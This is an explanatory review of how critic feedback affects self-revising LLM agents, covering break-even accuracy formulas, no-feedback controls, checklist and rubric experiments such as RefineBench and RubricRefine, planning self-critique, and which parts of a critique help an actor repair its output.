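# Structured feedback for self-improving LLM agents

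## How a critic's feedback changes an agent's output

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop. It reads a request, a file or the result of a program, chooses an action, and repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping condition. Many agents also revise their own work. The actor, which is the model or agent that does the task, produces an output. A critic comments on it, and the actor reads the comment and writes a new version. The critic can be a different model or the same model with a different prompt. Feedback is structured if a designer has specified in advance its content, its layout or how it is produced. In open-ended critique, the prompt just asks for comments.

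The actor receives a task x and produces a first output y0. The critic reads both and writes a critique c. The actor reads all three and produces a revision y1. If S measures quality, such as the share of tests a program passes or a reader's rating, the gain is S(y1) − S(y0). The gain can be negative because a revision may break something that was right before (a regression).

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, credits two systems from 2023 with establishing this loop. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes the output, comments on it and revises it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an evaluator scores a whole attempt at a task, a model turns the score into a written reflection, and the actor reads that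 reflection before trying again.

Feedback can change the current answer, as in Self-Refine, or the actions of the next attempt, as in Reflexion. It can also change a skill or prompt that the agent stores and reuses, or the model's weights if someone trains on the results. These changes differ mainly in how long they last. A better answer is gone when the episode ends, while an edited prompt or skill stays until someone edits it again. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) distinguish refining outputs while the model is in use from updating its parameters. They also point out that "self-improvement" can involve outside critics and verifiers (programs, tests or rules that check an output), but not a human who has to keep stepping in.

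### Scores, words and three kinds of structure

*A Survey on the Feedback Mechanism of LLM-based AI Agents*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues, sorts feedback by format into natural language, numbers and code. An example from Shinn and colleagues shows the difference between a number and a sentence. An agent in a simulated house has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, walks to desk 2, tries to switch on a lamp that is not there, and fails. The score records only the failure, while the written reflection notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the agent should find the lamp first. On the second trial, the agent finds the lamp first and succeeds.

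Written reflection is not enough on its own, though. Shinn and colleagues tested their system on 50 hard Rust programming problems, removing one part at a time. The base model, GPT-4, solved 60%. With tests but no written reflection it still solved 60%, and with reflection but no tests it solved 52%. With both it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so this evidence is suggestive at best. They attribute the drop to 52% to the agent continuing to edit correct programs because, without tests, it could not tell which ones were correct.

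"Structured" has at least three meanings in this literature, and it is common to run them together:

- Specified content means that the critique must contain certain things, however the critic words them. Self-Refine's prompts, for instance, call for a concrete phrase to change and a concrete action to take.
- Fixed layout means that the critique follows a set format. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, present a comment on a translation either as one paragraph or as labelled fields for overall verdict, key reasons, recommendation and rating.
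- Fixed procedure means that diagnosis, edit and check happen in a set order. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, extract each checkable claim from an answer, look it up in a database, and send back the correct value only where the check fails.

Feedback can have one of these three kinds of structure without the others. A rambling paragraph can name the exact line to fix, while a form with four labelled fields can contain nothing useful. If a system with all three kinds outperforms one with none, that result doesn't show that the labelled fields in particular caused the improvement.

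### The expected effect of one round

Suppose every output is simply right or wrong, and the actor changes an output only when the critic flags it. Let a be the share of first outputs that are right. Among the wrong outputs the critic flags a share t, and the actor repairs a share r of those. Among the right outputs the critic wrongly flags a share f, and the actor breaks a share b of those. Wrong outputs make up 1 − a of the total, so one round adds (1 − a)tr to accuracy and removes afb:

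new accuracy = a + (1 − a)tr − afb

The two terms cancel when the starting accuracy is a = tr/(tr + fb). The round raises accuracy if the agent starts below this value and lowers it if the agent starts above.

Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong outputs (t = 0.6) and 20% of right ones (f = 0.2), and the actor repairs half of the flagged wrong outputs (r = 0.5) and breaks half of the flagged right ones (b = 0.5). If 40 of 100 outputs start out right, the critic flags 36 of the 60 wrong outputs and the actor repairs 18. The critic also flags 8 of the 40 right outputs and the actor breaks 4, so accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.54. With the same critic and actor but 80 outputs right at the start, the actor repairs 6 and breaks 8, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.78. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of 0.75.

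Polat and colleagues prove the same identity, written for error rates, and put measured values into it. Where their models committed to a molecular formula, the formula was wrong 22% of the time. The verifier caught 82% of these errors, and the actor repaired 97% of those it caught. With breakage ignored, the identity predicts a remaining error of 4.5%, and they observed 4%. The identity is true by definition, so the match does not confirm a theory, but it does suggest that breakage was small. Finding errors was harder than repairing them. Across the kinds of claim they checked, the catch rate t ranged from 0.19 to 0.94, while the repair rate r stayed between 0.80 and 0.97.

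Many experiments have no separate flagging step, so they reveal only the products tr (the share of wrong answers that end up right) and fb (the share of right answers that end up wrong). *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) measured both for 29 open-weight models that reconsidered their own answers without outside information. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) measured them for models that re-solved arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solution. A worked solution is not quite a critique, but the same calculation applies. The break-even column below is calculated from the two rates.

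| Setting | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken | Break-even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths (Zhang) | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions (Zhang) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.2 reading Mistral's solution (Reitich) | 83.8% | 39.5% | 27.2% | 59% | 67.4% |
| Mistral reading Llama 3.2's solution (Reitich) | 34.6% | 80.4% | 5.8% | 93% | 85.2% |

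The first two rows have the same repair rate. The 70B model broke right answers less than a third as often as the 8B model, but it still lost about a point, while the 8B model gained more than 25. The tasks differ, so these results don't compare the models directly, but they show how much starting accuracy matters. Reitich expresses this as a ratio. For a round to break even, the repair rate has to be three times the breakage rate at a starting accuracy of 0.75, and nineteen times at 0.95. A critic that helped an earlier actor can therefore harm a better one, even if the critic hasn't become any worse.

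The totals before and after revision show only the net effect. The 70B model lost about a point because revision repaired 122 answers and broke 159. Keeping the repairs without the breakages would have gained it nearly four points. The formula also gives repairs and breakages equal weight, which a user may not. Zhang adds a weight λ for each broken answer, which changes break-even to tr/(tr + λfb). In the worked example, weighting a breakage twice as heavily as a repair lowers break-even from 0.75 to 0.60.

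*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated rounds of correction on a single question, assuming that the actor sees only its latest answer and that the two rates stay constant. Under these assumptions, the probability of a right answer converges to the break-even point, tr/(tr + fb) in the notation used here, and only better rates can raise that limit. With the rates from the example, an actor that starts at 0.40 goes to 0.54, 0.62 and 0.67 and gradually approaches 0.75, while one that starts at 0.80 falls towards the same level.

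However, a model's rates depend on the task, the prompt and what the critic can see. Self-Refine barely moved ChatGPT's accuracy on maths problems (74.8% to 75.0%) because t was low. In 94% of cases the model's comment on its own answer was that everything looked good, yet about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Even if every remaining comment hit a real error, t cannot have been above roughly 0.24. This is a common failure of self-critique, in which a model comments on its own output without outside information.

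An experiment can also hold the flags fixed to measure repair alone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes one in which the model learns only whether its first answer was right, so that t = 1 and f = 0. All five models were more accurate than under ordinary self-reflection, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. However, the questions had four choices, so a model that drops a wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. A repair rate of 0.33 on these questions is therefore not evidence that the model understood its mistake.

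A low r can result from a wrong critique or from poor uptake, where the actor fails to follow a good critique. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures in code optimisation and maths by hand. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The actor implemented good advice incorrectly in only 6%.

### Why a test needs a no-feedback control

The gain S(y1) − S(y0) measures the effect of the whole round. Besides the critique, the actor gets a second attempt, more computation and usually a look at its first output, any of which might change the result. A no-feedback control is a second attempt made without any critique. The effect of the feedback is the difference in score between the second attempt with the critique and the one without it.

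The measured effect of feedback can change considerably when it is compared with a second pass without feedback, which is the proper comparison, instead of with the first draft. In translation experiments by Liu and colleagues, a round of ordinary feedback lowered the mean quality score from 83.46 to 82.13 on a 100-point automatic metric, a drop of about 1.3 points. A second pass with no feedback, which they ran on 2,700 examples, raised the score by 0.39. Feedback therefore scored about 1.7 points below the second pass, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

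In other studies, controlling for the extra revision shrinks the gain credited to feedback. Self-Refine raised the share of programs that ChatGPT managed to speed up from 23.9% to 27.5%, but revision without feedback already reached 24.8%, a quarter of the improvement. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports a similar test on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 55.6% when it refined its answers without a critic stage and 58.0% with one, so the critique accounts for 12 problems. Polat and colleagues controlled for the extra turn by using self-critique without the database. On one kind of claim, this self-critique made 55 right answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones.

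Whether feedback appears to help can depend on the control it is compared with. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested small code models on 290 problem cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed, giving every arm the same budget of new outputs. Models that saw their failed program together with facts from running the tests solved 26 cases. Models that saw only the failed program solved 8, while models that saw neither and started afresh also solved 26. The test facts apparently made up for the harm of showing the model its own bad code. İşcan warns that a tie in this sample does not prove the two methods equivalent, and the models, at 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, are tiny by current standards. Still, someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget needs to compare feedback with a fresh start as well as with a retry that shows only the failed program.

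A second attempt can also raise the score without any change in the reasoning. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, noticed that a first answer which runs out of space or leaves a placeholder unfilled is unreadable to the automatic grader and counts as wrong. If the second attempt is readable and correct, it looks like a repair. They split the change in accuracy into a part from answers that were readable both times and a part from answers that were readable only once. In the 12 settings where unreadable answers were reasonably common, the second part tended to be larger. In five further settings with two much larger models, the total change reached 27.5 points and the part from answers readable both times was exactly zero. A no-feedback control gets the same second chance to produce a readable answer, so comparing against it should remove most of this effect, unless the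 critique also changes how the actor formats its reply. Counting the unreadable answers in each arm is an easy way to check for that.

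## When open-ended self-critique fails, and what a checklist adds

Self-critique rests on the hypothesis that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", in the words of the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*. If so, a model that reviews its own answer should catch some of its mistakes even without new information.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests open-ended self-critique on reasoning problems. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt. After one round, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.9% to 75.1% on school maths problems and from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions. GPT-4 lost 4 points on the maths problems and 2.5 on the commonsense questions. After two rounds, all four models scored lower than at the start on every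 problem set they were tested on. Huang and colleagues think the commonsense scores fell so far because the wrong options look plausible, so a request to review the answer pushes the model towards another option.

Earlier studies, including the one that introduced Reflexion, had reported gains on some of the same benchmarks. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule. The experimenters had compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop when they matched, so the model couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. With the same rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on the maths problems and 89.7% on the commonsense questions. A deployed agent can't use this rule because it requires already knowing the correct answer.

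How much a model loses depends on the wording of the request. Across three review prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the maths problems fell by between 0.5 and 3.5 points after one round. That test had only 200 questions, so a 0.5-point drop is a single question. For the stronger models of the time, the results are better evidence that open-ended review didn't help than that it did serious harm.

When several copies of a model criticised one another, they were also less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses per question and reached 83.0% on the maths problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

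Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, But Can Correct Them*, studied separately whether models can find a mistake and whether they can fix it. They conclude that self-correction fails because models cannot find their logical mistakes, and that models can correct a mistake once they know where it is. But these experiments all used models that are now several generations old, and mostly tested them on questions with a single right answer.

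### RefineBench: revising with and without a checklist

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 newer models on 1,000 problems. Nearly half are maths or statistics, and most of the rest are essay questions from Korean universities or the California Bar Exam. Each problem has a checklist with an average of 9.9 yes/no items. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from the problem and its reference answer, and the researchers edited it by hand. In a sample of 854 items, experts with doctorates judged 96% appropriate. GPT-4.1 grades each answer item by item, and an answer passes only if it meets every item.

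The model writes a first answer and can revise it up to four times, which makes five rounds. In the self-refinement setting, it gets no feedback and decides whether to keep revising. In the guided setting, it gets feedback after each round on which checklist items its last answer failed. Lee and colleagues also ran a version of self-refinement in which two models received the complete checklist from the second round on but had to identify for themselves which items they had missed.

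| Pass rate (%) | Round 1 | Round 5, no feedback | Round 5, complete checklist | Round 5, failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | not tested | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |

Across all 34 models, self-refinement changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Longer reasoning had little effect on these changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote better answers when it could reason for longer, but it still improved very little from round to round.

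Some models' answers got worse even though their pass rates stayed flat. Llama-3.1-70B met 35.0% of the checklist items with its first answer and only 29.1% with its fifth. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of that drop came in the third round, when about 19% of items went from met to unmet and 8% went the other way. Both models' pass rates had little room to fall because so few of their answers passed to begin with. Some models improved on the checklist measure, including GPT-5, which rose from 53.4% to 58.6%.

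Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can fix faults but struggle to identify them. Results with the complete checklist support this. It did not explain how to make the repairs, yet it raised the final pass rate by 43.6 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 44.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With guided revision, Llama-3.1-70B scored 65.1 points higher than with unaided revision. Giving it the criteria accounts for two thirds of that gap, and showing it which ones it had failed accounts for the rest. The proportions are similar for Gemini. In the second round, Llama did slightly better with the complete checklist (45.0%) than with the list of failed items (43.2%). The list of failed items helped only later, when Llama stalled at around 48% with the checklist alone, presumably because it couldn't identify which items were still missing.

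### The checklist is also the grading key

The problem with this inference is that the model revises with the same checklist that the grader uses, so it learns what earns marks, which is different from learning to find faults. Suppose the checklist for a law question includes an item on whether the answer discusses a particular defence, which the model never considered. Even a careful critic might not notice the omission without that item, but a model that has the item only needs to add a paragraph. The items may also contain part of the solution, since most of them derive from reference answers.

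Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests the same thing. When the models received feedback on only half of the checklist, they handled those items well but still struggled with the rest. Seeing some of the criteria apparently didn't make them better critics in general.

RefineBench doesn't include a first answer written with the checklist already in the prompt. Huang and colleagues ran that control on an older task, writing text that uses a given list of concepts. With the prompts from Self-Refine, self-critique raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the requirements in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-critique then lowered it to 75.1. The apparent benefit of critique had come from giving the model the full requirements after its first attempt. The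 same effect could explain part of the 44 points in RefineBench, though we can't tell how much from the published figures. In any case, someone who already has the criteria should put them in the first prompt.

Criteria that are not the grading key make for a better test. LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, had models write programs that call several software tools in sequence, for instance to plan a trip. Before the program runs, the same model acts as critic and writes a rubric from the task and the tools' documentation. The rubric covers four things:

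- whether the program uses the right tools
- whether each call matches the documented arguments
- whether the values it uses really come from earlier calls or from the task
- whether the final output has the right form

The critic marks each checklist item pass or fail, gives a reason and suggests a fix, for up to five rounds. In one example, the program passes "-pool" to a hotel-booking tool to mean "no pool". The tool has no such option, but the call raises no error. The critic marks the item as failed and suggests filtering out hotels with pools after the call. The final grade depends on whether the program returns the right value when it runs, which the critic never sees.

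Averaged over seven models, 62% of programs were correct without revision, 64% after free-form self-critique, 78% with one fixed rubric for all tasks, and 86% with a rubric written for each task. Although the average rose slightly with free-form critique, five of the seven models got worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, fell from 74% to 71% with free-form critique but rose to 88% with the task-specific rubric. So open-ended self-critique could still make a model worse in early 2026, although none of the experiments in this section covers the strongest models of late 2026.

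The fixed rubric scores 14 points higher than free-form critique, but its criteria may not account for all of that gain, because the rubric version also marks items separately, stops at a top score and keeps the best-scoring program. Moving from the fixed rubric to the task-specific one is a cleaner comparison, because only the criteria change, and it adds 8 points. Revision also matters, since success was 69% when LeVine and colleagues used the task-specific rubric only to choose among five finished programs. To check whether the model was simply approving its own work, they kept GPT-4.1 as the actor and replaced the critic with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which left the result almost unchanged (86.1% against 85.2%).

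The rubric's quality depends on the material the critic writes it from. The rubric still helped when the documentation was incomplete, but it did more harm than good when the documentation contained wrong parameter names. On a benchmark of mostly single-step tasks, it made no clear difference, and the task-specific version sometimes did harm by requiring a particular tool that the task did not need.

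A critique needs reasons and suggestions as well as a list of criteria. *CriticGen* (2026) describes a small model that learns to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer for a given rubric. With the rubric unchanged, the rate of improved answers fell from 73.5% to 60.5% when reasons were left out of the model's training, and to 61.6% when suggestions were left out.

### Two cases where critique did harm

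Fixed criteria don't guarantee a benefit. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes an agent that plans a data-processing job and criticises the plan before writing code. The critic works through fixed checks, such as whether the steps are in a workable order and whether the plan covers every part of the request, and rates the severity of any problems. The agent revises the plan until no problem is worse than minor or it reaches a limit.

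On 100 simple database queries, the agent solved 61 with the critique step and 68 without it. When Khurana also stopped the agent from repairing its code after errors, it solved 59 with critique and 64 without. The full system took 357 seconds, compared with 133 without critique. Khurana attributes the lower scores to over-correction. The critic raises unlikely cases, such as a filter that returns no rows, and the agent's defensive rewrites introduce errors that the original plan would have avoided.

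These differences come from single runs. In a separate test of run-to-run variation, the full system solved 60, 60 and 64 queries, so luck could explain part of a five-point difference, though both differences are in the same direction. Khurana suggests reserving critique for complex jobs. That seems sensible, but this comparison covers only simple queries, so it can't show that critique helps on complex ones.

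In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) found a less obvious drawback. Their system lists a scientific paper's limitations, and they compare this list with those that the paper's authors and peer reviewers named. A judge model scores each draft on criteria such as depth, originality and topic coverage, and any draft that scores below 8 out of 10 goes back with the judge's comments.

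With Llama 3 8B as the actor, this feedback raised precision (the share of generated limitations that match the reference list) from 36.6% to 44.8%, but lowered recall (the share of the reference list that the system found) from 66.5% to 53.8%. Al Azher and colleagues attribute this to the model refining the points it had already made and no longer exploring new ones.

Whether this counts as harm depends on what the list is for. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, a common way to combine them, barely changes, from about 47 to 49. Al Azher and colleagues prioritize recall because the reference list is incomplete, so a generated limitation that matches nothing on it may still be a good one. For a tool meant to catch what reviewers overlook, the gain in precision doesn't justify losing almost a fifth of what it used to find.

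More rounds of feedback didn't help either. With GPT-4o mini as the actor, the first round raised 15 of the 16 quality scores, but the second lowered 12 of the 16. The same judge wrote the feedback and gave the scores, so the second round mostly made the output worse even by the judge's own standards.

### Planning, where self-critique works

The strongest results in favour of self-critique come from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The experiments use planning puzzles such as Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A model writes a plan and then checks it. If it rejects the plan, the plan and the critique stay in the prompt for the next attempt, with up to ten rounds of critique. No outside information enters the loop. The table gives the share of correct plans for Gemini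 1.5 Pro and, as an upper limit, the share when a program does the checking instead.

| Correct plans (%) | No critique | Self-critique | Checking by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained about 21 points on the smaller Blocksworld set, so the effect is not limited to Gemini. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, gained nothing on Blocksworld and only a little on Logistics.

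The critique prompt is much more structured than an open-ended one. It contains the rules of the puzzle and instructs the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they hold, and write down the resulting state. In one published trace, the critic rejects a plan at step nine because the plan picks up a block that has another block on top of it. The critic also wrongly states that the lower block is not on the table, but it is right to reject the plan. The model needed three revisions to produce a working plan.

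Bohnet and colleagues tested this prompt on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, removing parts of it one after another. The full prompt raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Removing the rules lowered the final accuracy to 74.4%, and removing the three-step procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. The last version only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning through it, and accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

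This comparison avoids the difficulty with RefineBench. The rules were already in the planning prompt, so the critique prompt changed how the model looked for faults without adding information about what makes a plan correct. The comparison also supports a fixed procedure more strongly than a list of criteria, since removing the rules lowered the score by 5 points and removing the instructions for working through the plan lowered it by another 17.

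A stricter critic also gives the actor more attempts, because the loop ends as soon as the critic accepts a plan. The detailed prompt led to about 6,100 model calls, compared with 3,400 for the open-ended one, so some of the gain must come from the extra attempts. But the open-ended critic had the same ten rounds available and stopped early, often by accepting a wrong plan.

Even with the detailed prompt, most of the remaining errors are wrong plans that the critic accepted. Acceptance ends the loop, so later rounds can't correct these errors, and they accumulate. The critic very rarely rejects a correct plan, so f in the accuracy formula is close to zero, and the wrong plans it accepts are what limit accuracy. Voting among five critiques of each plan catches more of them, and raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6% in a version of the prompt with worked examples.

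*Refining Over Resampling* votes on the answers instead of the critiques. The model makes eight attempts at a maths problem, refines each one four times and submits the most common final answer, so a bad correction to one attempt rarely changes the result. The critique stage improved the scores of the smaller of two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on all five benchmarks, and on four of them the gain was larger than the 7B model's. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a model that starts lower has more to gain. The differences are small, though. On two competition sets with 30 problems each, the critique stage helped the small model solve one more problem in one set and two more in the other.

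Most of the small model's improvement came from refinement without critique. On MATH500, a plain vote over eight unrefined attempts scored 29.4%. Refinement without critique added 26 points, and the critique stage added only 2.4 more. Refinement also used more computation than the plain vote because it ran extra rounds with the same number of attempts.

In planning puzzles and programs that combine several tools, a critic can check each piece of the output against a written rule without first solving the whole problem, which helps explain these results. For example, checking that a block has nothing on top of it is much easier than finding a plan. By contrast, checking the answer to a maths word problem often means solving it again, with a fair chance of making the same mistake. With an essay, the critic may not know what standard the grader will apply.

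LeVine and colleagues' results vary by task, as this would predict. For the four OpenAI models, the rubric raised success by 41 to 48 points on travel planning, which requires passing information between three tool calls. On a trade calculator task, which is mostly arithmetic, it changed success by −1 to +2 points.

This pattern has exceptions. In RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions without feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while both gained little in maths and statistics. GPT-5 showed the reverse. This is a guess, but some models may have learned standard lists of what a legal answer should cover and be able to use them as their own checklists.

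The quality of the agent's first attempt also matters. Khurana's database plans also consist of steps that a critic can check one by one, but the first attempt was usually right, so the critic had few real faults to find and many chances to object to correct work.

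## What a useful critique contains

A critic can find a real fault and still not help, because the actor works only from what the critic writes down. A critique can have up to five parts: a verdict on whether the output is right, the location of the fault, the reason it is a fault, a proposed fix, and a note on which working parts to leave alone. In the accuracy formula, the verdict determines t and f, the rates at which the critic flags wrong and right outputs. The location, reason and fix mainly affect r, the share of flagged wrong outputs that the actor repairs.

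### The five parts in one example

Suppose an actor has written this Python function to find the median of a list of numbers:

```
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item at position len(xs)//2. Positions start at 0, and // divides and rounds down. For [1, 2, 3], the position is 1 and the function correctly returns 2. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the position is 2 and the function returns 3. The correct median is 2.5, the mean of the two middle values.

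Each row of the table adds one part to the critique. The last column gives a mistake the actor could still make with the critique up to that row.

| Part added | What the critic writes | A mistake the actor could still make |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The function is wrong. | Add a check for empty lists and change nothing else |
| Location | The fault is in the position, len(xs)//2. | Use (len(xs)-1)//2, which gives 2 for [1, 2, 3, 4] |
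| Reason | A list of even length has two middle values and the median is their mean, but the function returns only the upper one. | Average the items at len(xs)//2 and len(xs)//2 + 1, which gives 3.5 |
| Fix | For even lengths, average the items at len(xs)//2 - 1 and len(xs)//2. | Sort with xs.sort(), which gives the right median but reorders the caller's own list |
| What to leave alone | Keep using sorted(xs), and keep the result for odd lengths. | None of the above |

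The actor can infer from the verdict that some input gives a wrong result, but not which one. The location rules out the sorting as the cause. The correct result, 2.5, is not in the list, so no single position can work, but the actor can't infer this from the location. It can infer this from the reason, along with which inputs are affected, and a strong model could then write the fix. Spelling out the fix mostly gives the actor one less chance to make a mistake.

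If a critique gives a fix without the reason for it, the actor may apply the fix too broadly. For example, if the critic writes only that a median function should average two particular items, the actor may do this for every list. The function would then return 1.5 for [1, 2, 3], when it previously returned the correct median, 2.

A capable model would probably guess the even-length problem from the verdict alone, because the median is a textbook function. Guessing is harder in a long program or a legal essay, where the error could be in far more places. The parts of a critique also overlap. A reason usually implies the verdict, and a fix that quotes the code to replace also gives its location. An experiment that deletes one part may therefore leave much of that part's information in the others.

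### A verdict or a score on its own

*CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between a verdict and a full critique. The task is to correct grammatical errors in Chinese sentences while changing as little as possible. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, corrects a sentence, reads a critic's comment and revises once. The model sees the whole critique in one version, while in the other it sees only a message that its answer is correct, or that the answer is incorrect and it should try again. The same trained critic judges the answer in both versions, so they differ only in what accompanies the verdict.

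Precision (P) is the share of the actor's edits that are right, and recall (R) is the share of needed edits that it makes. The overall score, F0.5, combines them as 1.25PR/(0.25P + R), which gives more weight to precision.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.73 | 11.53 | 19.03 |
| Qwen3-8B without critic training | 20.37 | 8.42 | 15.87 |
| Trained critic, verdict only | 20.05 | 14.12 | 18.50 |
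| Trained critic, full critique | 47.62 | 42.22 | 46.44 |

When the actor received only the verdict, it fixed more of the real errors, but a larger share of its edits were wrong and the overall score fell slightly. The full critique more than doubled the score. The untrained critic also wrote comments, but the actor did worse with them than with no critic. Chang and colleagues think a general-purpose model doesn't apply the standards of this task.

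However, the 28-point gap between the verdict and the full critique reflects more than the value of explanation. The critic was trained on 253,223 critiques built from grammar exercises with reference corrections, and its suggestions can contain the corrected wording. Chang and colleagues also trained an actor directly on corpora from the same sources. That actor scored 52.48 without a critic and only 54.46 with a full critique. Much of the untrained actor's gain therefore probably came from the critic supplying corrections that the actor had never learned. All these scores come from the development set, which Chang and colleagues also used to choose their settings.

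Maths problems show a similar gap. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, took a 7B model that they had already trained by reinforcement learning, in which correct answers earn a reward. It still failed about 29% of its training questions in all four attempts. They gave it its failed solutions to revise, with one of three messages:

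- With a statement that the solution was incorrect, 2.09% of the revisions were valid.
- With the same statement and the right final answer, 1.98% were valid.
- With a step-by-step assessment of the solution, 36.47% were valid.

The model successfully revised its solution to 55.37% of the questions when given step-by-step critiques, compared with 7.05% when given only the verdict. Only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid. If the 36.47% counts only revisions that followed a valid critique, the rate over all revisions could be as low as 22%, still about ten times the rate for the verdict alone.

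The result with the right answer is odd, because the actor could have copied it. Either the actor hardly ever did so, or copied answers didn't count as valid. In any case, knowing the answer apparently didn't help the actor work back to its mistake.

Zhang and colleagues built on this with a training method called Critique-GRPO. When all of a model's first attempts at a question fail, the model revises them using critiques. Reinforcement learning then makes the correct answers among the attempts and revisions more likely. The trained models answer test questions without a critique, and the type of critique used in training mattered much less here. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the 7B model scored 44.62% after training with verdicts and 47.08% after training with step-by-step critiques. The best comparison method that used only numerical rewards reached 42.66%. Adding the critique-guided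 revisions accounts for only 0.6 points of the 4.4-point gain over that method, and giving extra weight to correct revisions unlike what the model usually writes accounts for another 3.1.

A score is more informative than a verdict because the actor can see whether it is getting closer, but a score doesn't show which way to go. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measures how well a score guides a model when it is the only feedback. The experiments use embeddings, which represent texts as vectors so that similar texts have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.

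In one experiment, a model had to write a text close to a hidden target. Its only feedback was the cosine similarity to the target of its latest attempt and of its best so far, and it had three further rounds to improve. This feedback had a weak effect when the target was a real text or a gap between existing texts. In three of four sets, the text moved towards its own target by 0.024 to 0.027 more than towards the other targets. Aguilar Martín detected no effect for targets far from all existing text.

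In another experiment, closer to ordinary critique, GPT-4o read a research paper, proposed a follow-up paper and revised its proposal twice. In one version, the feedback was a single number, the proposal's similarity to the closest paper that later cited the original. In a second version, another GPT-4o call reviewed the proposal in up to 80 words. A control prompt only asked for an improved proposal.

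Aguilar Martín measured how far the ideas turned towards the later papers, using a measure designed to separate direction from distance. In a replication on 150 papers, the score turned the ideas by 0.003 more than the control, and the written review by 0.004 more. Neither difference was statistically detectable. When the prompt instead revealed the title of one real later paper, the ideas turned by 0.032 more than the control. Given the uncertainty, the score or the review could have had up to 46% of the title's effect.

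Written comments did not beat a score here, but the reviewer had never seen the later papers and had no information about where the ideas should go, which the title did contain. A written critique is useful when it gives the actor information it doesn't already have or can't easily work out. A vague paragraph may add no more than a score.

### Where the fault is

The argument for including an error's location in a critique comes from a 2023 study by Tyen and colleagues, which suggested that a critic could help just by pointing to the wrong step.

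Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why this should help so much. Suppose a solution has L steps, each step has S options, and only one sequence of steps is correct. If the critic only says whether the whole sequence is right, the actor may have to try all S^L sequences. If the critic names the first wrong step, the actor knows that every earlier step is right and only has to try other options for that one, so it needs at most about S × L attempts in total. If the critic also supplies the correct step, the number falls to about L. With five steps and ten options for each, the actor would need up to 100,000 attempts in the first case, about 50 in the second and about 5 in the third.

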